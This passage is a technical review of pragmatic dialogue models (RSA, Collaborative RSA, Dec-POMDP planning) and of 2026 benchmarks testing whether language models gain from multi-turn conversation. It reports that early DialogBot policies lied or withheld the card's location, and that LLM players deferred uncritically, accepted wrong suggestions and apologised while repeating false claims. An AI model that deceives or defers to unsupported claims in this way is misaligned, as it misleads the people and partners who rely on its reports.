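A model that predicts well what people say may also reproduce their mistakes and habits. The people in this experiment did badly under the model's payoffs. An average game, with a 75% chance of success and just under three actions, scores about −98, compared with −100 for giving up at once. Players never saw these payoffs, and Khani and colleagues chose the 50-point cost and $\alpha$ based on the data. The threshold of 0.25 is therefore a property of the model, and nobody has measured whether people require that much improvement before they send another message.

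Two players who could agree on a code beforehand would do far better. Khani and colleagues counted 146 different messages in the filtered games but only 64 possible private states, so the players could assign a different message to each state. The first player would then reveal their whole private state in one message, and the second would click on the goal. They would score 0 every time, which is the maximum because nobody may click on the first turn. Such a code would look nothing like English. Khani and colleagues say the same of optimal strategies in general, which is why they did not look for one.

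The filtering also made the task easier to model. It removed a quarter of the games, and the removed games were longer on average. In many of them, the only excluded words were less common synonyms such as "round", but some contained questions such as "what color", which PIP cannot represent. Even with the simplified vocabulary, people's messages came 17th on average in the model's ranking, so PIP often ranked other messages higher. PIP could also check every private state because there were only 64, whereas a board of 20 objects would have over a million.

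### Truthfulness as a by-product of shared reward

In *Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory*, Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues (2013) used planning to build players rather than to predict what people do. They simplified the Cards game so that two agents had to find the ace of spades and both stand on it. ListenerBot could search and take advice but could not speak. DialogBot could also send any of five messages: "top", "bottom", "left", "right" and "middle". It tracked what its partner probably believed and chose messages for their effect on those beliefs. They ran each pairing from 500 random starting positions and gave the agents 50 moves each time.

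| Pair | Success rate | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| Two ListenerBots | 84.4% | 19.8 |
| One of each | 87.2% | 17.5 |
| Two DialogBots | 90.6% | 16.6 |

The mixed pair got about half the benefit because ListenerBot found the card first about half the time and couldn't tell its partner.

DialogBot came to follow Grice's maxims without being programmed to. Early versions of its policy sometimes lied about where the card was, or found it and kept quiet. Those versions earned less reward, because a misled partner takes longer to arrive, so the algorithm replaced them with versions that reported the truth. DialogBot had no word for the bottom left corner, so when the card was there, it alternated between "left" and "bottom". People disclosed information gradually in the same way in InfoJigsaw.

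The experiment supports truthfulness, relevance and saying enough, but Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that five messages are too few to test for clarity or for saying no more than is needed. The success rates also don't isolate the benefit of reasoning about a partner, because only DialogBot could speak. A fairer comparison would have included an agent that reported what it saw without modelling anyone's beliefs.

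In a companion paper, *Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs*, Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky (2013) increased the number of messages to nine, including ones for the four corners. A listener that reasoned about the speaker's choice then took "top" to mean the middle of the top edge, since a speaker in a corner would have named the corner. People in the Cards corpus used the word in much the same way.

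### Why the best plan is out of reach

PIP and DialogBot both use approximate plans. In the general problem, called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), several agents share a reward and each must choose actions from its own history of observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete with two or more agents. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. By comparison, known exact methods for a single agent with incomplete information take only exponential time.

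The problem is difficult because the two policies must be chosen together. A lone agent can work out its best action after one history without considering histories that didn't happen. With two agents, each agent's best action depends on what the other would do after every history it might have had. The number of combinations grows very fast. If each agent receives one of two observations at each step and has two actions to choose from, each has 62 possible histories over five steps and $2^{62}$ possible policies, or more than four quintillion.

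Bernstein and colleagues base their proof on a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two positions on an enormous grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position, and they avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling. The agents can't talk, so to always avoid the penalty they must agree on a complete tiling in advance, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

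If the agents could send messages without penalty, they could report everything they see. Pynadath and Tambe proved that full disclosure is then at least as good as any other policy, and that planning for the team becomes no harder than planning for one agent with incomplete information. If messages carry a penalty, the problem is NEXP-complete again. Messages in InfoJigsaw are short and reduce the score, so full disclosure doesn't make the problem easy there. But NEXP-completeness describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, and doesn't rule out an exact solution for a game this small.

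Even a much simpler planning problem is hard. Suppose two players each have one fixed private state, and a planner has a complete table of the correct yes-or-no answer for every combination. The planner must work out how many bits the players need to exchange to be right every time. Andrew Yao asked in 1979 how hard this is. *Communication Complexity is NP-hard* (Hirahara, Ilango and Loff, 2025) gives a short proof that it is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. In its version of the problem, one player can send several bits in a row. *NP-Hardness and Additive Inapproximability of Deterministic Communication Complexity* (Gaspers, He and Mackenzie, 2025) independently proves the same result, and also proves it for players who strictly alternate, as Yao originally specified. It shows that even estimating the answer to within a fixed number of bits is NP-hard. A computer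 has checked the paper's constructions.

Practical planners have to take shortcuts. The Cards board has 231 squares, so there are more than 12 million ways to place two players and a card. Vogel and colleagues grouped the squares into 16 regions, which left 256 combinations of one player's position and the card's. DialogBot needed a second copy of these to represent its partner's beliefs, which raised the number to 65,536, and another level of nested beliefs would have raised it to almost 17 million. They stopped at one level by having DialogBot assume that its partner was a ListenerBot, which never considers anyone else's beliefs. This assumption was false for both players in the most successful pair, which consisted of two DialogBots.

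## Keeping track of beliefs over a long conversation

DialogBot tracked its partner's beliefs from turn to turn, but only in a game with 16 regions and five messages. The RSA equations work for any list of states and messages, but they describe a single message. Fried and colleagues noted in their 2022 survey that models with this kind of nested reasoning had been limited to single turns. If the equations are run again for each new message and nothing else changes, the speaker has the same state and prior at turn five as at turn one, so every message has the same probability as before. The listener also interprets the fifth message without taking the first four into account.

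Some researchers have tried to fix this by letting literal meanings depend on the conversation so far, often by computing them with a language model given the earlier messages. Estienne and colleagues object that this treats the new message and the old ones as a single joint choice, although the speaker can no longer change the old ones. Their alternative, Collaborative RSA (CRSA), treats the history as fixed and keeps track of what each message revealed about its sender.

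### What the players maximise

In CRSA, two players each have a private state and try to find a task answer $y$. In InfoJigsaw, $y$ would be the position of the goal. In a medical consultation, the private states are the patient's symptoms and the doctor's knowledge, and $y$ is the diagnosis. Both players know a joint prior, which gives the probability of every combination of two private states and an answer.

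The players take turns speaking. Let $s$ be the private state of whoever is speaking, $r$ the listener's private state, $u$ the message and $h$ the history. At each turn, the model looks for the speaker $S$ and listener $L$ that maximise this gain:

$$G = H(U \mid s, h) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log L(y \mid u, r, h) - C(u)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the message given the speaker's state and the history. It is zero if these determine what the speaker will say, and highest if the speaker chooses at random. The second term is $\alpha$ times the listener's value, which is the log of the probability that the listener assigns to the right answer, minus the cost of the message.

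The formula extends a result by Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020). In *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, they proved that ordinary RSA maximises a sum of the same form, without the history or the second private state. They interpret high entropy as low effort, because choosing exactly the right words takes more care than choosing at random. A round of reasoning never lowers the sum, but the listener's value on its own can fall, which contradicted a common assumption about RSA.

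Estienne and colleagues derive the speaker by holding the listener fixed, requiring the probabilities of all messages to add up to one, and setting the derivative of the gain to zero. They then hold the speaker fixed and do the same for the listener. The results are

$$S(u \mid s, h) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_{r,\,y} b(r, y \mid s, h)\,\big[\log L(y \mid u, r, h) - C(u)\big]\Big)$$

$$L(y \mid u, r, h) \propto \sum_{s} B_h(s)\; P(s, r, y)\; S(u \mid s, h)$$

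The speaker doesn't know the listener's state, so its rule averages over the possible states, weighted by the belief $b$. The listener applies Bayes' rule and adds up the probabilities of the speaker states that lead to the same answer. The two calculations alternate until the gain stops rising.

The memory of the conversation is in $B_h$. For each private state a player might have, it multiplies together the probabilities that a player in that state would have sent the messages this player actually sent:

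$$B_h(s) = \prod_{i} S(u_i \mid s, h_i)$$

The product runs over the earlier turns $i$ at which that player spoke, and $h_i$ is the history before turn $i$. Estienne and colleagues call this product a belief, but it becomes a probability distribution only after it is multiplied by the prior and rescaled. In the speaker's rule, for example, $b(r, y \mid s, h)$ is proportional to $B_h(r)\,P(s, r, y)$.

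PIP already updated beliefs this way. CRSA is new in deriving the speaker and listener from a single gain and in including the task answer explicitly.

### Two turns by hand

On the same three-object board, both players now know that each has exactly two candidates and that they share exactly one, the goal. All six combinations of private states are equally likely. A message is "top", "middle" or "bottom" and literally means that the object there is one of the sender's candidates. Messages have no cost, and $\alpha = 2.5$. As before, the letter player's candidates are the middle and bottom objects, and the digit player's are the top and bottom.

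The letter player speaks first. Her partner has either top and middle or top and bottom. If she says "middle", a partner with top and middle knows the answer, while a partner with top and bottom has to guess between two. "Bottom" has the opposite effect, so she says each with probability 1/2. The same is true of any other pair of candidates.

She says "middle". The product for her is now 1/2 if she has middle and either top or bottom, and 0 if she has top and bottom. The digit player had already ruled out that pair because it is his own, so he still thinks the goal is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

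He replies "top", which is true whether he has top and middle or top and bottom. If he had top and bottom, he would say "top" half the time. If he had top and middle, he would have known from her message that the goal was in the middle. Saying "middle" would have told her where it was, while "top" would have left a literal listener with an even chance of being right. He would then be $2^{2.5} \approx 5.7$ times as likely to say "middle" as "top", so the probability of "top" would be 0.15.

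| Digit player's candidates | Goal | Probability of "top" | Her belief with CRSA | Her belief with RSA run afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and middle | Middle | 0.15 | 23% | 50% |
| Top and bottom | Bottom | 0.50 | 77% | 50% |

If she ran RSA from scratch, both probabilities of "top" would be 1/2 and she would learn nothing from the word. CRSA uses the fact that he had already heard "middle". These figures come from one round of reasoning. A second round raises her belief in the bottom object to about 95%, and a third to 99.9%. When he speaks again, she multiplies the new probabilities by the ones from this turn.

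### The card game

Estienne and colleagues tested CRSA in a simulated version of InfoJigsaw that uses a row of cards. Each card has a letter, A or B, and a digit, 1 or 2, and the players look for a card marked A1. There is at most one, and "there isn't one" is a possible answer. A message is a position where A1 may be.

The experiment ran for 500 rounds of six turns each, with $\alpha = 2.5$. It measured how often the listener's most probable answer was correct and how much the conversation reduced the listener's uncertainty about the right answer. The main comparison was with a single-turn version of the model, which has two private states but no memory. The other comparisons were with a literal listener and a listener that ignored the messages and used only the prior.

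CRSA did best on both measures. The models without history did no better at the end than at the start, apart from differences between the two players' roles. Estienne and colleagues then added a rule to the literal meanings that players could not return to a position after moving on from it. With this rule, the single-turn model appeared to improve over the conversation, but CRSA did not change, which suggests that CRSA was already using the same information.

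In one simulated game, the letters were AABBAA and the digits 221212, so A1 was in position 5. The players named positions 1, 5, 5, 5, 2 and 5. The program draws messages at random according to their probabilities, so it occasionally chooses an unlikely one, such as position 2 here. By the last turn, the digit player's most probable guess at the letters was close but not exactly right, because nobody had mentioned position 6, but the players didn't need the whole sequence to find the card.

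The result depends on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was 1 or below, every model that used repeated reasoning ended up with uniform probabilities. Zaslavsky and colleagues had proved that 1 is the dividing line in a simple form of RSA where every word fits every meaning at least slightly, and that below it speaking at random maximises the gain. Yet when they compared RSA with people's answers in a reference game, the best fit was at $\alpha = 0.9$ after a single round of reasoning, and further rounds eventually made the predictions worse. CRSA with $\alpha = 2.5$, repeated until the gain stops rising, may therefore describe an ideal pair of players better than it describes people.

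### The doctor and the patient

The second experiment used conversations from *MDDial* (Macherla, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which fills sentence templates with symptoms and diagnoses from a medical dataset. In each conversation, a patient reports a symptom, and the doctor asks about others before naming one of 12 diseases. Estienne and colleagues assumed that the doctor always has the same medical knowledge, so only the patient's private state varied. They estimated the prior by counting how often symptoms occurred with each disease.

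No simple rule determines when a sentence such as "Yes, most of the times" is true, so Estienne and colleagues used a language model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, to supply the word meanings. They gave it two example conversations and, when it played the patient, a list of symptoms. The model then assigned a probability to each message in a fixed list. These probabilities served as the literal speaker, the starting point for the pragmatic calculation.

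| Model | Perplexity of the messages | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| CRSA | 15.362 | 8.5% |
| RSA run at each turn | 15.395 | 8.5% |
| Language model alone | 60.835 | 7.9% |

Perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probability to the messages that actually occurred. Ordinary RSA cut perplexity by about three quarters, and CRSA lowered it by only a further 0.2%. The diagnoses were no better than random guessing, which would be right 8.3% of the time with 12 equally common diseases. Two older models that Macherla and colleagues trained on these conversations did better, diagnosing 28.7% and 47.5% of cases correctly, although they often didn't ask about enough relevant symptoms.

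Estienne and colleagues report that the doctor's belief about the patient stayed close to uniform throughout, which made the two sets of equations almost identical. This can happen whenever the language model gives a reply about the same probability for every list of symptoms. Each factor in the product is then nearly the same for every list, so even a long conversation adds little information. Estienne and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model might help.

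Another option is to separate the meaning of a sentence from how likely someone is to phrase it that way. *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue* (2023) describes a system that translates each message into a symbolic statement. The system then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using a simple formula for how likely the partner is to make that statement in each state.

### When the assumptions fail

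Both players must know the same joint prior, because each uses it to work out how the other would speak. If their priors differ, they will calculate different probabilities for the same message, and the errors can build up as they multiply more of these probabilities together. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers supply the prior.

Agents with different priors can still communicate, but they need more bits. *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (Haramaty and Sudan, 2012) considers a sender and a receiver whose probabilities for any message differ by at most a factor of $2^\Delta$. With identical priors, the sender needs an average of about $H$ bits, where $H$ is the entropy of the sender's distribution. When the priors differ, an earlier scheme by Kalai and colleagues needs at most $H + 2\Delta + 3$ bits, so a fourfold disagreement raises this limit by four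 bits. That scheme requires both sides to share a string of random bits. Haramaty and Sudan's scheme doesn't, but its encodings get slightly longer as the number of possible messages grows. In both schemes, the sender uses extra bits to allow for the disagreement, whereas CRSA makes no such allowance.

CRSA also needs complete lists of private states, answers and messages. With six cards, there are 64 possible states for each player, seven answers and six messages, so each round of reasoning involves about 172,000 combinations. With 20 cards, there would be about 460 trillion. In Collaborative Battleship, Grand and colleagues avoid listing every board by sampling boards that fit the conversation so far. This requires a program that can generate such boards, which they wrote by hand, and they suggest that less tidy settings would need a learned one. Estienne and colleagues propose, but have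 not tested, representing private states as vectors of numbers and reasoning about tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce) instead of whole messages.

The third assumption is that private states never change. Udagawa and Aizawa (2021), in *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments*, collected 5,617 conversations from a game in which private states change. Two players see overlapping parts of a field of moving dots and must choose the same dot. After each success, their views shift and they choose again, up to five times. Sometimes the dot they chose before is no longer visible to both, so they must find another.

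| Players | Success on first turn | Previous dot still shared | Previous dot no longer shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 73–88% | 95–98% | 82–92% |
| Neural network with a copy of itself | 47–80% | Over 99% | 49–82% |
| Neural network with a person | 45% | 82% | 44% |

The ranges cover views with four to six dots in common. People did better after losing a dot than on the first turn, so their earlier agreement evidently helped them agree on a new dot. One player, for example, reported losing sight of a light dot but still seeing the darker dot that had been beside it. The network, which is far smaller than current language models, could keep an agreement but was little or no better at replacing a lost dot than at agreeing on the first one.

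CRSA would have a different problem in this game, because every past message remains in the product at full strength, even if it describes something that has since moved. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that estimates which skill its teammate is currently using, assuming that the skill stays fixed only within a short window of recent steps. For each new window, it starts from a prior based on how often the teammate has completed each skill so far. The method tracks what a teammate is doing, but a similar window could limit how long old messages count in a conversation.

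### Updating a shared record instead

Four years before CRSA, Anderson, in *Tell Me Everything You Know*, proposed a simpler way to extend RSA to several turns. The model represents the common ground as a probability distribution over possible worlds, meaning complete descriptions of the facts under discussion. The speaker picks a world from their own beliefs and describes it, using the common ground as an estimate of what the listener already thinks. After each message, the pragmatic listener's conclusion shifts the common ground a little:

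$$\text{CG}_{\text{new}}(w) \propto \text{CG}_{\text{old}}(w) + \eta\, L_1(w \mid u)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of the shift. Suppose four people are equally likely to be under discussion, and only Nancy and Sally study a humanity. With Anderson's usual rate of 0.2, the message "they study a humanity" raises Nancy and Sally from 25% to about 29% each and lowers the other two to about 21% each. CRSA would have reduced the other two to zero because the message is literally false of them, and no later message could have raised them again. Anderson's method updates more slowly but limits the damage from a misunderstanding.

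Anderson also gives each player a separate version of the common ground, so that they can disagree about what they have established. A lower learning rate for private beliefs lets a listener accept a statement for the sake of the conversation while doubting it. CRSA has neither feature. Both players use the same history and probabilities, and only $\alpha$ can represent doubt about the speaker.

Averaging probabilities works badly when each player holds part of the answer. Suppose one player knows that the mutual friend is Nancy or Katie, and the other knows that it is Katie or Ina. Averaging their beliefs gives Katie only 50%, but multiplying them identifies her with certainty. In Anderson's simulations, a player convinced that the friend is Nancy and one convinced that it is Katie end up giving both names equal probability. This may be a reasonable way to compromise between two opinions,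 but not to combine two reliable observations. The model also doesn't represent a separate task answer or a player's beliefs about what the partner privately knows.

Speakers with no firm beliefs also cause trouble, because they describe a world at random and may contradict a partner who knows better, so the common ground swings back and forth. Anderson lets such players pass unless their confidence exceeds a threshold. To reduce repetition, speakers can also favour worlds that are much more likely under their own beliefs than under the common ground. Anderson demonstrates these behaviours in example simulations but does not measure success at a task or compare the model with human conversations. Anderson acknowledges that speakers should choose messages to reduce the uncertainty in the common ground, whereas the model has them describe one world at a time. CRSA comes closer to this, because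 its speaker values a message by how much probability the listener then gives to the right answer.

Neither method plans ahead. CRSA maximises the gain at each turn separately, as if the listener had to answer straight away, which is like cutting PIP's horizon to one turn. It therefore gives no extra value to a message that is useful mainly because of the reply it will prompt. CRSA also has no equivalent of clicking, so it cannot compare the downside of sending another message with the risk of acting now.

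## Whether language models gain from talking back and forth

Players can solve some problems with far fewer bits if they plan around each other's replies, which CRSA doesn't do. Pointer chasing is a standard example from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together.

### What taking turns can save

Alice and Bob each hold a private table of 1,024 numbered entries, and every entry contains a number from 1 to 1,024. Alice looks up entry 1 in her table, Bob uses the number she finds to choose which entry to look up in his, and they continue alternating. They want the number they reach after four look-ups. Each number takes ten bits, so if they take turns announcing what they find, starting with Alice, they need 40 bits. If Alice instead sends her whole table so that Bob can follow the chain alone, she needs $1{,}024 \times 10 =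 10{,}240$ bits.

Players can also save a turn with less communication. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes a way to do this when the players only need to know whether the final number is odd or even. They first tell each other whether each of their entries is odd or even, which takes one bit per entry, and can then skip the last message. In an older method by Nisan and Wigderson, the players exchange a random sample of entries and skip a message when the chain passes through the sample. The older method helps only with long chains; for four look-ups, the recommended sample would be larger than the table.

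Shortcuts can only partly reduce the extra communication that a missing turn requires. Viola (2025), in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma*, considers the case where the wrong player speaks first and the pair get no extra message to make up for it. Bob then has to say something useful before he knows which of his entries matters. Viola proves that any deterministic method that is always right needs more than $n/8$ bits for tables of $n$ entries, even to find a single bit of the final number. With 1,024 entries, that is more than 128 bits, over three times as many as the players use when they take turns in the right order.

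Adding turns beyond one per look-up helps much less. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) proves that a chain of $k$ look-ups requires on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ bits, however many turns the players take. Announcing each number in turn uses about $k \log n$ bits, which is close to the best possible.

### How many turns a game needs

The interactivity level of a game is the number of messages the players need before one of them can answer well, if every message has to be short. Unlike reasoning depth, it counts actual messages. Let player 1 be the one who answers, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the private states, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the rules by which the players turn what they know into messages of at most $n$ tokens. A game is at a given level if some choice of rules brings the expected score above a target $c$:

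$$\text{Level 0:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{score}(s_1)] > c$$

$$\text{Level 1:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{score}(s_1, m_2)] > c, \quad m_2 = f_2(s_2)$$

$$\text{Level 2:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{score}(s_1, m_1, m_2)] > c, \quad m_1 = f_1(s_1),\; m_2 = f_2(s_2, m_1)$$

At level 0, player 1 needs no help. Labelling a picture that only the partner can see is at level 1, because the partner can send the label. Suppose player 1 must check whether her picture contains more beads than her partner's. She asks how many beads his picture has and he replies "three", so the game is at level 2. Each higher level adds one message at the start. The four-step pointer chase is at level 3 if messages are too short to hold much of a table, because Bob can give the answer after Alice sends him a message, he replies, and she sends another.

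The level depends on the cap $n$ and on how the players can use a message. InfoJigsaw would be at level 1 for two players who had agreed on a code beforehand, but people limited to two ordinary English words per message usually needed more messages.

### Five games on a fixed budget

A benchmark from 2026 tests whether language models benefit from conversation. It gives each pair of players a total of 256 tokens, divided equally over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With two turns, one player summarises what it knows and the other has to answer immediately. If more turns raise the score, the players must be making good use of the replies, because they have no extra tokens.

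| Game | What each player has | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A position from the same chess game | Decide which position came first |
| COVR | One of two pictures | Answer a question about both pictures |
| MD3 | One has a target photograph, the other a set of photographs | Find the target or report that it is missing |
| Tangram | The same, with abstract shapes | Find the target or report that it is missing |
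| Name-game | A table of people and their attributes | Find the one person in both tables |

A program can check every answer. The name-game resembles MutualFriends, but the players have a strict word limit, and all the attributes must match. The models included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images. The Gemini 2.5 models played with and without "thinking", a mode in which they reason privately before writing a message.

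More turns usually didn't help. On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking answered 61.5% of questions correctly with two turns and 58.8% with sixteen. Without thinking, it improved from 53.2% to 59.3%, still below the thinking version's score with a single summary. Perhaps the extra turns let the non-thinking version do some of the reasoning that the thinking version was already doing. On the two image selection games, performance got worse with more turns.

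Scores in the name-game did rise with more turns, because more turns allowed more guesses. The models usually suggested one person per turn and asked whether the partner knew them. A simple program that proposes a random person each turn, without repeats, improved in much the same way, and with 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking. If each table has nine people, as in one of the benchmark's prompts, two players can name almost everyone they know in 16 turns. A better strategy would be to ask about an attribute that rules out many people at once.

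Short turns may themselves hurt performance. In *TeamGym* (2026), a set of decision problems for teams of agents with different information, the average success rate rose from 55.3% to 78.6% when the cap on each message increased from 32 to 128 tokens. Raising it to 256 made no difference. The fixed-budget test gives players 32 tokens per turn in its eight-turn version and only 16 in its longest, so these tight limits might cause some of the decline. However, the message length needed can vary by task, and the models in the five games seldom used all the tokens they had.

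### Deference, density and coherence

One suspected cause was deference. A model that gives way too easily might abandon a correct view based on its own private state because its partner disagrees. In eight-turn chess games, one player suggested an answer before either had committed to it in 42.9% of games for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking and 21.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking. Suggestions that the partner accepted were right 90.0% of the time for Flash and 95.0% for Pro. These rates were higher than the models' overall success rates of 83.4% and 91.4%, so agreement was associated with success.

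Those percentages are high partly because most suggestions were right. When a suggestion was wrong, a Pro partner accepted it about half the time, and a Flash partner did so more often. The models therefore weren't good at catching each other's mistakes, but they made too few wrong suggestions for this to explain much of the failure.

The models often took a deferential tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking used some form of the word "apology" in 19.6% of its eight-turn chess games. In one game, a Flash player apologised for misspeaking about a bishop and then repeated the same claim. The designers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, and it flagged uncritical agreement or acceptance of an unsupported claim in 16–20% of chess conversations. The rates barely differed between models and were not clearly related to success.

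The designers also measured lexical density to see whether the models were wasting words. It is the share of content words in a conversation multiplied by a score for how new the words in each turn are, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the photograph game, models scored between 40 and 70, while people doing a similar task scored about 25. Higher density did not go with more wins. In chess, Gemma 3 12B had the highest density and did no better than chance. It wrote phrases such as "strong central pawn structure", which are full of content words but hardly help a partner work out which position came first.

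This measure is a poor test of whether a message is informative. It ignores what the partner already knows or needs to know, and it gives repeated words less credit, even if the players are sensibly narrowing the options to one candidate. It also favours conversations that end early. The result shows that filler wasn't the main problem, but a dense message can still be useless.

The remaining linguistic explanation was coherence, which the designers measured using centering theory. This theory tracks whether neighbouring utterances are about the same thing. Their score gives three points for continuing with the same topic in a prominent position, two for keeping it in a less prominent one, one for a smooth change of topic and none for an abrupt one, and averages these over the conversation. Thinking lowered this score, even though it improved chess results. Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking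 produced the most coherent conversations in the benchmark, averaging 2.41 in eight-turn chess games.

The score can be high even when the players make little progress, as when one asks "Do you know a Pisces?" and the other says no, which keeps the topic the same. A low score can reflect a real misunderstanding. In one name-game, a player's reply strongly implied that Ethan was the Leo who worked at Tesla and liked Miles Davis, when she had moved on to a different person. A partner who draws pragmatic inferences would be more likely to be misled by this than one who reads literally. Because the score can't distinguish harmless routine exchanges from effective planning, it doesn't rule out poor planning as the cause.

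### Ending the conversation too soon

In almost every setting, each player used fewer than 50 of its 128 tokens. The two smaller open-weight models often finished the image selection games early. In name-games with only two or four turns, players that proposed a single person left much of their allowance unused. Running out of tokens therefore can't explain all the failures. But unused tokens alone don't prove that a player stopped too soon, because a good question can be short.

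In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly. They gave a model a problem with some facts missing and let it ask a truthful answerer for them, usually for up to ten turns. In their logic problems, they knew exactly which facts were needed, so they could check whether a model had enough information when it answered, separately from whether the answer was right. Some of their results are below.

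| Model | Enough information, 1 fact missing (logic) | Enough information, 3 facts missing (logic) | Correct answer, 3 facts missing (logic) | Enough information, 4 facts missing (gene regulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.8% | 75.8% | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 38.0% | 69.8% | 90.6% |

In the gene regulation problems, models had to predict which stable state a network of genes would reach. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than GPT-5 on these and much worse on logic, so stopping early isn't a fixed trait of a model. On the logic problems with three missing facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of 3.2 turns, against 4.7 for GPT-5. Gemini still answered 69.8% correctly, largely because a model can guess the answer to a true-or-false question, so a benchmark that counted only correct answers would hide much of the early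 stopping.

Models usually noticed that information was missing but underestimated how much. When a logic problem lacked two facts, they were more than four times as likely to underestimate the number missing as to overestimate it. Asking for a needed fact on the second turn instead of the first made little difference for 12 of 14 models, changing the rate at which they got enough information by no more than five percentage points. When three facts were missing, models that took more turns tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.66.

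In the logic and gene regulation problems, spreading a fixed number of requests over more turns often worked better than making several at once. This is the benefit expected from pointer chasing, since each answer can guide the next request. Simple arithmetic problems did not show the same benefit, and models restricted to one request per turn often stopped early and guessed. One setting of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, obtained everything it needed in only 60.1% of problems with four missing quantities. It made an average of 2.4 requests when it needed four.

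These models had to ask questions but never had to share information. The answerer had no goal or questions of its own, much like the Spotter in Collaborative Battleship. Huang and colleagues' measure doesn't cover another failure that can occur in a game where both players have information to share, which is that a player ends the conversation before its partner has learned enough.

### How people do it

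An earlier project recorded people playing a version of the photograph game by voice. They found the right picture 86–91% of the time, more often than any model in the benchmark. Conversations averaged 5.5 turns of 10.6 words each, or about 60 words in total. Half the turns had five words or fewer, and people often just said "okay" to show they had understood.

People and models played different versions of the game. People had no limit on words or turns but were trying to finish as many pictures as possible in five minutes. They had to tell the target from 12 other pictures, whereas the models had six, which made the task harder for people. The task was also easier for people in one respect, because the target was always there and "no match" was never the right answer. Speech also encourages short turns and quick confirmations.

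The comparison of efficiency is less certain than the comparison of success because people's language was counted in words separated by spaces, and language models often split a word into several tokens. The benchmark's prompts equate 32 tokens with 22 words, so 60 words would be about 87 tokens. Two models using just under 50 tokens each would use slightly more than that. If the models' totals are in their own tokens, people were more successful than the models but used only slightly less language.

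Models use far more words than people when nobody limits them. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), which compares people and models on a repeated reference game, models averaged about 59 tokens per turn in successful rounds and people averaged seven. Failed rounds were longer than successful ones, but the length may not have caused the failures, since players also talk longer when they are already confused. Setting the number of turns in advance, as the five-game benchmark does, helps with this problem.

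### Can an extra turn do harm?

In theory, an extra turn can't lower the best possible score if the cap on each message stays the same, because the players can ignore the additional message and keep their previous plan. Any game at level $k$ is therefore also at level $k+1$.

In the fixed-budget test, the token cap per turn shrinks as turns are added, but players can still follow the two-turn plan. In a two-turn game, the opening player sends up to 128 tokens and the partner answers. In a 16-turn game, the opener has eight turns of 16 tokens, also 128 in total, so it could send the same summary in eight parts while its partner waits. As long as the summary still works when split, an ideal pair should do at least as well with 16 turns as with two. The decline on COVR for Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking is therefore a failure to use a strategy the rules allow.

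The same reasoning doesn't cover every increase in the number of turns, because splitting the token budget more finely can rule out a plan that worked before. In a four-turn game, the partner can read a 64-token opening before replying with 64 tokens, and the opener then gets 64 more. With eight turns of 32 tokens, the partner must answer after reading only half of that opening, and its own reply is also split across two turns.

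Even with equal caps, the guarantee applies only to the best possible rules for writing messages. The formal definition considers every possible rule, but the benchmark's designers also say that a game's level depends on the model, since a stronger one can write better summaries and infer more from them. A particular model may be unable to ignore an extra turn, because whatever the players write becomes part of the next turn's input and can distract them or prompt a premature answer.

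The designers also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash with a constant number of tokens per turn, so that longer conversations had a larger total budget. Neither model improved consistently on COVR or the two image selection games. Both improved in the name-game by making more guesses. Gemini 3.5 Flash also improved in chess, probably because the players could describe more of their boards. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking improved at chess only when the total budget was at least 1,024 tokens. With thinking, it did better when it had more than two turns.

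Other tests from late 2026 give little reason to think that longer conversations help by themselves. In *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026), pairs of GPT-4o agents with different views or tools talked for up to 30 turns to solve puzzles. They succeeded in 60.5% of 400 conversations, and unsuccessful pairs often repeated a strategy that had already failed. *AgentWorld* (2026), which tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek R1-70B on longer collaborative tasks, also found that more communication did not mean better collaboration. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the fixed-budget test because the agents decided how much to say. GPT-4o is also an old model, and none of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

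### When asking first works

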